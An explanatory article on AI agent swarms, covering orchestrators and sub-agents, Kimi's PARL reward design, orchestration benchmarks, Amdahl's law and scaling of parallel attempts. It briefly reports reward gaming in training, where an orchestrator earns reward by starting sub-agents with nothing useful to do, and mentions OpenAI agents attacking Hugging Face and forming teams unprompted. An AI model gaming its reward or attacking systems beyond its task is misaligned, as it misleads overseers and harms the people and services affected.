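# AI agent swarms: solving problems in parallel and verifying the results

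## What an agent swarm is, and where human groups reach their limits

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported a study in which nearly 2,000 AI agents analyzed data from millions of mouse brain cells in parallel and finished in 32 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* from IT之家. Each agent took one disrupted gene, examined how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. The researchers then combined the findings into an atlas that links genes, cell changes and earlier research.

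An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model reads the state of the task, chooses an action such as running a program or querying a database, reads the result and chooses again. An *agent swarm* is many agents, from dozens to thousands, working at the same time on one problem. Often one agent, the *orchestrator*, splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results, while each *sub-agent* works on one part and reports back. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, used the simplest form of this arrangement, with one lead and 999 helpers, to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Agent Swarm, a product from the Chinese AI developer Kimi, the orchestrator creates its sub-agents as the task requires. For example,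 to find the top three creators in each of 100 niche YouTube topics, the orchestrator first defines the topics and then starts 100 sub-agents to search them in parallel.

A swarm can also work without an orchestrator. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, hundreds of them formed teams and divided up the work unprompted, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Some critics of the coverage objected that "swarm" makes a fairly neutral technique sound frightening or alive. The technical term is "multi-agent AI", but Understanding AI keeps "swarm" because these agents were mostly clones working together.

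The objection has some force, because biologists already used "swarm" for animals that find food, choose nest sites or coordinate their flight through local signals, without a leader directing them. Social scientists extended the idea to crowds of people whose averaged estimates are more accurate than most of the individual guesses. The standard example is Francis Galton's ox-weighing contest of 1906, where the guesses varied widely but their mean was very close to the true weight. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) apply this older sense to language models. They put eight estimation problems to three models, in 960 prompts, and combined the answers. Everyone in such a crowd answers the same question, and the combined answer is better because individual errors cancel, whereas the 2,000 agents in the brain study mostly answered different questions and gained from dividing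 the work. Present-day swarms sometimes vote as well, but a swarm that only votes is more like Galton's crowd than like a research team.

### Why human groups stop gaining from size

Human groups that divide work run into trouble at modest sizes. In a group of *n* people, each member can talk to *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels when each pair is counted once. If the group grows 100-fold, from 10 people to 1,000, the number of channels grows 11,100-fold, from 45 to 499,500.

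Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 software project, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* explains that the expected gain from splitting work among *N* programmers grows in proportion to *N*, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of *N*. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it talking with each colleague. Ten people then have 355 useful hours left between them. The total peaks at 820 hours with 40 people and falls to zero with 81, because everyone spends the entire week talking.

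Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom, and Brooks himself called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* also lists a cause that doesn't depend on the number of pairs, the "ramp up" time newcomers need before they become productive. The people best placed to teach them are usually those already working on the late project.

Groups fall short of their potential in other work besides software. The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in 1972 that a group's resources and the demands of its task determine its potential productivity, which the group then fails to reach. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives his account as an inequality in which actual productivity is at most potential productivity minus *process loss*. Part of the loss comes from coordination, when members wait for one another or repeat work. BCcampus' *Group Performance*,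 a chapter of an open psychology textbook, also discusses social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in a group than alone. The chapter's summary adds a term for process gain to the formula, since groups sometimes do better than their members' separate abilities would predict. A group's potential depends on the task. Ten people can pack ten times as many boxes as one person, but ten cars in convoy travel at the speed of the slowest.

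Agents avoid some of these limits. A developer can start a thousand copies of a model that already knows the programming language, without having to recruit or pay them. Brenne and Meske count recruitment and pay among the main obstacles to large human crowds. A hierarchy with one lead and 999 helpers also needs only 999 channels instead of 499,500, but human firms can organize the same way, and in both cases everything must pass through the lead.

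Process loss does not go away in agent swarms. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a colony in a video game. After a bad first night, they dropped many of their early projects and drifted into bureaucracy. Four of them took 11 minutes to decide who would be "sole fertilizer operator", a post that covered one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. One informal trial in a game gives little evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is familiar from human committees.

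### Three meanings of "beyond human group capacity"

Claims that swarms outdo human groups mix together three claims that need different evidence: that swarms finish sooner, that they cover more than a team could, and that they have solved problems no team had solved.

A claim that a swarm is faster than people needs a comparison with a human team doing the same task to the same standard. Timing must start at the same point for both, and the swarm's total should include the time engineers spend preparing it and the time people spend checking its output. The brain study had no such comparison. In *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, OpenAI offered the prospect of clues to Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months". As IT之家 points out, the human figure behind this, several months to a year, is PerturbAI's own estimate, and no team worked alongside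 the agents. The estimate also assumes that people would work serially, while the 2,000 agents worked in parallel. Twelve researchers who divided the genes among themselves would reduce a year's work to a month if they lost no time to coordination. Kimi's claim that its swarm works 4.5 times faster is based on a comparison with sequential execution, not with people.

The advantage of swarms in breadth is harder to attribute to the choice of baseline. The Virtual Biotech, a Stanford system described in the journal *Science* in September 2026, used more than 37,000 agents to process data from 55,984 clinical trials, according to Volný's *Vědci sestavili virtuální firmu s tisíci AI specialistů*, a Czech report. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* gives roughly 50,000 trials in less than a week and reports the researchers' view that human teams could need years. This is also the developers'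 own estimate, but it is plausible. At an hour per trial, the work would take about 28 person-years. A hundred trained readers could finish it in three or four months, so the limit on how much a human team can cover is usually its budget.

A claim that a swarm has covered many trials needs both a count of the entries and a random sample of them checked against careful human readings of the same trials. Fifty thousand entries are much less useful if a tenth of them are wrong and nobody knows which tenth. Volný adds that a large number of outputs doesn't independently confirm a result, since the agents may share errors or work from the same incomplete data.

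The brain study partly tests this. In its largest test, the swarm cited over 700 papers and a single agent cited 11. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that in a blind comparison of 20 pairs of reports, biologists preferred the swarm's report in 75% of their judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest ties. It also notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. This is decent evidence that many agents write a fuller report than one. It doesn't show whether the explanations are true, because experts can prefer a report that is wrong, and the study included no human team.

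Claims to have solved an open problem need the strongest evidence. Someone must show that the problem was really open, that the answer is right and, if the swarm is to get the credit, that fewer agents would have failed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper when TechSpot published *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026). Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well and that the company had not run the experiment because of its cost. Understanding AI reports that he gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and attributed the result to a very powerful model.

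### A proof that few people could vouch for

All three kinds of claim fail if the answers are wrong, and large human collaborations had trouble showing that their answers were right long before language models existed. The best-known case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of a set of precisely defined infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, as The Aperiodical's *Just how big is a big proof* (2016) explains.

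*An enormous theorem* (Elwes, 2006) puts the proof at over 10,000 pages in some 500 journal articles by more than 100 authors; Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* gave 15,000 pages in 1985. Daniel Gorenstein, who oversaw the programme, dated its completion to February 1981. Many mathematicians doubted him, and gaps did come to light afterwards. According to *An enormous theorem*, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed seven years and two further books to close the largest gap, and had finished by 2004.

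Each article had authors who could answer for it, but the theorem's proof depends on every article being sound. If each of 500 articles had a 99.9% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all were sound would be only about 61%. Errors can also arise between articles, since one author may use another's result under conditions for which it was never proved. Scientific American later compared the proof to the stones of the Great Pyramid strewn across the Sahara, "with only a few people who know how they fit together". Those few were growing older, and in 2011 Aschbacher, Smith and two colleagues produced an outline to help the next generation understand the proof.

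Meanwhile, other mathematicians kept using the theorem in number theory, geometry and logic. A University of Warwick page says that nobody can realistically check the original proof and that doubts may linger, and gives this as the reason to finish a second, unified proof by a handful of authors. The Aperiodical expected that version to fill eleven volumes and 5,000 pages.

### Producing an answer and checking it

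Dividing the classification among a hundred people sped up producing the proof much more than checking it. Swarms widen that gap because they produce work at machine speed. Left to Solve, a website that a French engineering student launched on 26 November 2026, lets volunteers point their AI agents at open mathematical problems. Within days it reported 2,616 solved. A program checks every submission, but Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that some accepted proofs are valid but answer the wrong question, because someone mistranslated the original problem into the program's language. Many of the problems come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, where a question may have stayed open only because nobody had tried it.

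A *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects an output, and its *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Even a low rate matters when most of a swarm's answers are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers are right, a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the 900 wrong ones will accept 145 answers, of which 45, or 31%, are wrong.

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, but it does not check whether the problem was stated correctly. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can catch only the faults those inputs expose. Another AI agent can review almost any kind of output as fast as the swarm produces it, though it may make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews. A person can judge whether the swarm answered the right question, but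 has time to read only a small part of what thousands of agents write.

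## Splitting a problem and delegating the parts

How the orchestrator divides the work affects what a checker receives. For example, when asked to rank 30 countries by how strictly they limit fluoride in drinking water, the orchestrator looks for independent parts, writes a brief for each, starts the sub-agents and reads their reports. Then it either assigns more work or writes the answer.

Looking up the Japanese limit doesn't require knowing the French one, so 30 sub-agents can search at the same time, but the ranking has to wait for all of them. A less obvious dependency is that a country may have both a legal maximum and a lower recommended level, so the orchestrator must decide which one to use before the searches start. Otherwise each sub-agent will decide for itself, and the 30 numbers may not be comparable.

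*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) represents such dependencies as a graph. Each node is a *task unit*, a piece of work with one responsible agent, and an arrow leads from unit *h* to unit *g* if *g* depends on the result of *h*. A unit can run as soon as its inputs are ready. An agent can be responsible for several units and work on one while another waits.

Once the problem is split, each sub-agent needs a brief. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new sub-agent by its role, the model that runs it, the tools it may use and its context (the text it starts with). In AutoSwarm, a brief also sets the expected output, the files the agent owns and the conditions its result must meet. These details matter because a sub-agent may know nothing about the task beyond its brief. "Find Norway's fluoride rules" may produce a page of background. A usable brief requires the sub-agent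 to report the legal maximum now in force, in milligrams per litre, with a link to the legal text, or to report "none found" instead of guessing.

The sub-agents then search, and each returns a short report. If each reads 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and reports back in 500, the orchestrator reads 15,000 tokens instead of 1.5 million. It compares the reports with the request. It may find that two countries are missing and that one limit is a thousand times higher than the rest because a sub-agent confused micrograms with milligrams. It then sends out three more briefs and repeats the loop.

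AutoSwarm makes this last decision more formal. A result counts as accepted only if it meets the conditions in the brief and a reviewer, normally the agent that delegated the work, approves it. A unit can start only when reviewers have accepted every result it depends on. If a reviewer rejects a result, the unit goes back to the same agent with its earlier output and the corrections. If the requirements change, earlier acceptances no longer count. If a unit fails, the work that depends on it can't start, and the supervising agent has to find a replacement or change the plan. These rules keep unreviewed results from spreading, but they can't stop an error that the reviewer, which is also a language model, overlooks.

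### Fresh context in exchange for a partial view

A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and an agent's searches, results and notes accumulate in that space. When a single agent reaches its 25th country, the space still holds material from the previous 24, most of it irrelevant. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on the model behind Kimi's Agent Swarm, gives this as a main reason to delegate: an agent working step by step on a long task can use up its reasoning depth and tool-call budget before it finishes. A new sub-agent can use the whole space for one country.

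The drawback of delegating is that the orchestrator receives only the reports, not the work behind them. If the sub-agent for Norway finds two official documents that disagree and picks one, its report may contain a single confident number, and the orchestrator, having seen neither document, has no reason to doubt it. Li and colleagues require each handoff to include the result, supporting evidence and remaining limitations. That helps, but reports of 5,000 tokens instead of 500 would put 150,000 tokens into the orchestrator's context and bring back some of the crowding that delegation was meant to relieve.

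Splitting can also hide connections between the parts. If a dozen countries copied their limit from the same international guideline, no single sub-agent would detect the connection, and the orchestrator could find it only if the reports happened to mention the guideline.

### Why Kimi trains only the orchestrator

A developer can ask any capable model to orchestrate by describing the job in a prompt. Kimi trained its model to orchestrate, using a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. PARL trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on earlier versions of the model that are *frozen*, meaning that training doesn't change them.

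One reason is that it is hard to tell from a final result which agents deserve credit. If 19 of 20 sub-agents do good work and one returns a wrong number that spoils the answer, a reward based on the answer would discourage all 20. If the answer is right despite a careless sub-agent, the reward would encourage the carelessness. (A later section covers the separate problem of working out afterwards which agent caused an error.) Kimi's training avoids assigning credit to sub-agents by treating their output like a web page that the orchestrator reads and reacts to. The orchestrator learns from what it did with that output.

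The other reason for freezing the sub-agents is stability. If they were learning too, a brief that worked well in one round might fail in the next because the sub-agents had changed. Kimi starts with small sub-agents to save computation and later moves to larger ones. The likely drawback is that the orchestrator picks up habits that suit these particular sub-agents, and the sub-agents never learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator.

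*Kimi K2.5* defines the reward as a sum of three terms:

*r* = λ₁ × *r*(parallel) + λ₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term scores the final answer, which in principle is all that matters. Used alone, though, it tends to produce what Kimi calls *serial collapse*. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate does badly when it tries, so it goes back to doing everything with a single agent and never gets to practice delegating. The parallel term counters this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

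Rewarding an orchestrator for starting sub-agents creates a new problem, because it can earn the reward by starting dozens with nothing useful to do. Kimi calls this *spurious parallelism*. The finish term rewards assigned subtasks that sub-agents complete, which reduces the incentive to assign empty or impossible ones. An orchestrator could presumably still earn this reward with trivial subtasks, but the weights on both rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the answer.

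After that, the choice of tasks and a limit on time keep the orchestrator delegating. The Kimi team wrote training prompts that require a wide search across many independent sources, or several lines of reasoning that come together late. They also included jobs such as analysing long documents and downloading many files. A single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. According to the report, accuracy on the training tasks and the amount of parallel work rose together.

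### Counting critical steps

A limit on the total number of steps would punish delegation, since 30 sub-agents take more steps between them than one agent does. Kimi therefore limits *critical steps*, a measure that borrows from the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. The calculation divides a run into stages. In each stage *t* the orchestrator takes *m*(*t*) steps, usually one, and may start a group of sub-agents, of which the *i*-th takes *s*(*t*, *i*) steps. The stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent, so over all stages from 1 to *T*

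critical steps = Σ [ *m*(*t*) + max over *i* of *s*(*t*, *i*) ]

In an example run with three stages, the orchestrator first takes one step to start four sub-agents, which need 8, 10, 12 and 30 steps. It then takes one step to start two more, which need 5 and 6, and finally writes the answer itself in one step. The run takes 74 steps in total, but counting only the slowest sub-agent in each stage gives (1 + 30) + (1 + 6) + 1 = 39 critical steps. One sub-agent accounts for 30 of those 39, so the orchestrator gains most by dividing that sub-agent's job.

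| How the orchestrator divides the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 74 | 39 |
| The 30-step job becomes three jobs of 10 steps | 74 | 21 |
| The same, but each of the three needs 4 extra steps to read the background | 86 | 23 |
| The same, plus ten more sub-agents with 5 steps each in the first stage | 136 | 23 |

The ten extra sub-agents in the last row save no time, so an orchestrator judged by critical steps has no incentive to start them, but it has little incentive to avoid them because the measure excludes the cost of running them. The measure also counts a step that waits a minute for a slow website the same as one that takes a second.

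Kimi's figure of 4.5 times faster is the best case for searches that cover many items, not an average. *Kimi K2.5* reports that in the developer's own tests of such searches, the swarm also had a higher item-level F1 score than a single agent, 79.0% against 72.8%. This score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found.

Kimi advertises Agent Swarm with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. If a step is roughly a tool call, that averages 15 calls per sub-agent for K2.5 and about 13 for K2.6, so the newer swarm has more sub-agents but doesn't give each one a longer job. How much adding sub-agents can shorten a task depends on what share of the work has to happen in order, which the next section covers.

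### How well current models orchestrate

SwarmBench, published in August 2026 by Gao and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares models in the orchestrator's role on 400 samples across eight tasks. Three tasks mainly test whether the orchestrator can divide a problem: downloading a set of files (11 on average), answering questions about more than 24 documents, and solving hard mathematics problems. Three test whether it gives the right work to the right sub-agent: writing a review from several perspectives, finding the cause of a failure in a computer system, and hunting for treasure on an unknown map. The last two test how well it combines the parts: writing a long survey article and filling in a table from web searches.

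To test only orchestration, the researchers hid part of the task from the orchestrator and did not let it use tools or answer by itself. It could only create sub-agents and choose a model for each from a pool of cheaper models, each with a short description. The researchers tested ten models as the orchestrator. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5 out of 100, and led on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.5, and the small Qwen3-30b-a3b came last with 25.2. GPT-5-mini, the best of the pool models when working alone, averaged 24.4.

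The researchers didn't run GPT-5.4 alone, so the results don't show that a swarm doubles a model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both lists, and its scores give a closer comparison.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading files | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions about many documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Hard mathematics | 31.6 | 44.0 |
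| Review from several perspectives | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Treasure hunt | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Long survey article | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Table from web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Average | 23.8 | 33.1 |

The largest gain came on questions about many documents, which run to more than 200,000 tokens and where fresh context should help most. Scores for downloading files fell, although the task looks ideal for dividing, and two other orchestrators also did worse on it than GPT-5-mini alone. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Haiku's sub-agents could run on other models. With about 50 samples per task on average, the small differences are probably meaningless. Every system did poorly at tracing a failure to its cause, with a highest score of 10.

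Kimi K2.5, the model that Kimi had trained to orchestrate, finished ninth of the ten with 32.8. It ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. PARL seems to have been more reliable at training the model to work in parallel than at training it to divide work well. However, the test also put Kimi's model at a disadvantage, because it had unfamiliar sub-agents and could not use tools.

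Spending more did not reliably help either. On five of the eight tasks, some cheap runs came close to the best results, and Qwen3-30b-a3b often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397b-a17b and scored lower. Gao and colleagues put this down to extra rounds and repeated work by weak orchestrators. They also had a language model grade each orchestrator on dividing the problem, delegating the parts and combining the results, and compared its grades with human ones. Orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining the returned pieces into one answer.

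Some of this weakness may be easy to fix. The same team collected lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each sub-agent model was good at, and added them to the orchestrator's context before the next run. They report that scores improved on several tasks without any training.

AutoSwarm, from the University of Hong Kong in October 2026, compares a single agent with a team, which SwarmBench mostly does not. Li and colleagues tested an existing coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, against a team of copies of it running on the same model. Both attempted the 20 long programming tasks in LongCLI-Bench, where an attempt passes only if the program meets the new requirements and everything that worked before still works. The researchers also compared AutoSwarm with other multi-agent systems, including Codex's built-in sub-agents, on 117 crafting problems in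 a simulated version of Minecraft. Twenty of these problems have no solution, and the correct answer is to say so. A third test used 80 tasks from the work of an investment banking analyst.

AutoSwarm's developers report that it completed more tasks than both single agents and the other multi-agent systems. This is some evidence that explicit conditions for accepting a result help, even on crafting problems, where one step often needs the product of another and less can run in parallel. But the developers tested their own system, and the samples are small. Each setup attempted the 20 programming tasks twice, so a single attempt moves the score by 2.5 percentage points. They ran each system only once on the crafting problems. A team of agents also normally uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison would let the single agent use the same amount by making further attempts.

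### One gene per agent

The brain study of October 2026 needed little of this machinery because its data were already divided. In March, Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) had published an atlas of the mouse brain, *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. They used the gene-editing method CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 genes linked to disease and measured which genes were active in about 7.7 million cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). Each disruption makes a natural task for one agent, which explains why the swarm had nearly 2,000 agents.

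The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences. Their work amounted to a single round of the orchestrator's loop, and the split came from the experiment itself.

The 32 minutes cover only the interpretation of existing data. They exclude the experiments that produced the atlas and those that will have to test the explanations, as menow.fr's *Des milliers d’agents IA analysent des cellules de cerveau de souris* points out. IT之家 reports that the atlas took months to produce and that the partners had been working together for about a year.

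Part of the gap between the swarm's 700 references and the single agent's 11 comes from the design, since many agents with one gene each will write and cite more than one agent with all the genes in a single context. A single agent that took the genes one at a time, with a fresh context for each, would presumably find about as many papers as the swarm but take much longer. If so, the extra references come from dividing the material, and running the agents in parallel makes the work faster.

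In the blind comparison, biologists preferred the swarm's report in 75% of their judgements. They considered novelty, support from the evidence, priority for further work and confidence. The reported shares are consistent with 60 judgements, three for each of the 20 pairs. The margin is wide enough to take seriously even with only 20 pairs.

But the biologists could not tell whether an explanation was true, because nobody knows yet. A language model can often find papers that make a list of altered genes look meaningful, and more references make a wrong explanation more persuasive. Researchers could test for this by giving some agents data with the gene names swapped. If biologists found those reports just as convincing, their preference would be weak evidence about the biology.

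The agents did reproduce some conclusions of earlier research, which is a better sign. But Shi and colleagues had posted their analysis seven months earlier, so the agents may have found its conclusions in a literature search instead of discovering them independently in the data.

Two of the new leads, the genes *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, show how much work remains. IT之家 reports that in some neurons of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, disrupting *Tsc2* changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons more than disrupting *Tsc1* did. This is surprising because the two genes work together to regulate cell growth and metabolism, so losing either might be expected to have much the same effect. The difference could help explain the brain abnormalities in tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease. It could also arise if the editing worked less well on *Tsc1* in those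 cells, so the laboratory would first have to rule that out and repeat the experiment. An agent that saw the results for only one gene could not have made the comparison, which is a reason to combine the agents' reports with care.

The other lead concerns *DCTN1*, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare disease that can cause symptoms like those of Parkinson's. When researchers disrupted the gene, genes responsible for producing cholesterol became more active. According to Tom's Guide, the agents connected this with earlier findings that cells make more cholesterol when they have trouble transporting it internally. They asked whether a faulty *DCTN1* changes where cholesterol ends up inside neurons, and whether that contributes to the damage.

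Researchers can't answer this question from the data, which record gene activity but not cholesterol. They would have to measure where cholesterol collects in neurons without a working *DCTN1*, then correct its distribution and see whether the cells stay healthy. If the cells deteriorate anyway, the change in cholesterol is probably a side effect of the disease. If they recover, researchers would still need to find out whether the same thing happens in people.

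## What more agents add: speed, coverage and diminishing returns

Amdahl's law puts a limit on the time a swarm can save when part of the work must happen in order. It goes back to an argument that the computer designer Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about machines with several processors. Suppose agents can divide a fraction *f* of the work among themselves, while the rest takes as long as before. Then *N* agents finish *S* times as fast as one agent, where

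*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and agents can share 95 hours of that work. A hundred agents need 5 hours for the part that must be done in order and 0.95 hours for the rest, so they finish 16.8 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents finish 19.6 times as fast, which saves another 51 minutes. Adding more agents can never make the job more than 20 times as fast, because the part that must be done in order still takes 5 hours.

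| Share of the work that agents can divide | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula can also estimate how much of the work ran in parallel from the measured speedup. If Kimi's best result, 4.5 times faster, came from runs with 100 sub-agents, then about 79% of the work ran in parallel, and even a million sub-agents would have made it only 4.7 times faster. The true share may have been higher, because the formula assumes that all the sub-agents finish together, while Kimi's measure of critical steps allows for a slow sub-agent.

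Amdahl's law also leaves out the time that agents lose to briefs, reports and repeated work. Economists allow for such losses with a different formula, in which *N* workers do *N* to the power λ times as much work as one in the same time. If λ is 1, there are no such losses. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists find for human teams. A hundred agents would then work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours on the same job. The formula sets no upper limit on the speedup, so it can't hold for very large swarms if part of the job must be done in order.

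In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain, according to Understanding AI. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. The smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents in that test sped up the work without improving the final result.

### Many attempts at one problem

Agents can also all attempt the same problem in the hope that one of them succeeds. The chance that at least one does is called *coverage*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *N*, so

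coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, a hundred attempts have a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a thousand have a 63% chance, and three thousand have a 95% chance. A swarm can therefore solve a problem that a single agent would almost certainly fail, even when the swarm's agents are no better than that one.

Extra attempts raise the share of problems solved more slowly on sets of real problems, because the problems differ in difficulty. The table compares two imaginary sets with an average success rate of about 5% per attempt. In the first, every problem has a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, while in the second, half the problems have a 10% chance and half have a 0.01% chance.

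| Attempts per problem | Solved if all problems are equally hard | Solved if half are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

A hundred attempts are enough to solve the easy half of the mixed set, and the next 900 raise the total by only about four points. Putting the average success rate into the formula would give far too high an estimate. Copies of one model also tend to try the same approaches. If a problem needs an approach that the model never produces, *p* is zero and more attempts don't help.

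A swarm also has to recognise the right answer once an agent has found it. With *p* = 0.001, a thousand attempts produce on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones. If the answers are formal proofs, a proof assistant can pick out the right one. No comparable checker exists for explanations of gene activity, and a checker that makes mistakes can cancel much of the gain from extra attempts, as the section on AI reviewers explains.

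Many tasks have a scorer that grades each attempt on a scale, so what matters is the best score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, use a simple model of this. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* independent attempts is

μ + σ × *a*(*N*)

where *a*(*N*) is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The step from 1 agent to 10 therefore adds twice as much as the step from 100 to 1,000, which costs a hundred times more.

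The researchers then measured the effect by giving agents running on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips, writing computer-checked mathematics and attacking a web browser. Each agent could call the scorer and improve its work any number of times. About 100 agents worked separately on each task. A group of 20 achieved between 60% and 94% of the full group's gain, and a group of 50 achieved between 81% and 100%.

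### Five ways to arrange a team

Separate attempts involve no cooperation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined what cooperation adds by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. The first version of the study covered 180 configurations across four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and the latest covers 260 across six. Each configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark.

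The teams usually had three agents, plus an orchestrator in arrangements that used one. All had the same tools and task instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
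| Independent | Not at all; the system combines their results at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Centralized | Only with an orchestrator, which assigns work and combines the results | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Decentralized | Directly with one another, in rounds of debate | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | With an orchestrator and, to a limited extent, with one another | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, teams that communicate succeed about as often as one agent and take four to six times as many turns. But results differ greatly across the six benchmarks. In the next table, the percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent.

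| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Lowest reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for a financial analyst | 34.9% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
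| Tasks on the command line | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |

The finance questions are easy to divide. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third compares it with the market, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. The centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the crafting game, each action changes the stock of materials on which the next action depends, so there is little work to delegate. An agent that receives a summary of the stock may plan to use materials that are already gone. Kim and colleagues argue that messages use up the computation the agents need to keep track of such changes.

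The penalty on crafting may be smaller for some teams of agents, though. AutoSwarm, whose rules keep dependent steps in order, did better than other multi-agent systems on similar problems.

Kim and colleagues later added two benchmarks, software repair and the command line, with only 20 tasks each. A single result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the small differences on these benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

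The comparison is also uneven. Kim and colleagues write that they matched all the systems on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they allowed the single agent at most 10 steps and the centralized team up to 45 (five rounds in which each of three sub-agents took three steps). They also report that the single agent achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralized team. The two succeeded almost equally often, so this figure is inconsistent with equal token use. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on crafting look even worse, and part of their gain on finance may come from the extra computation.

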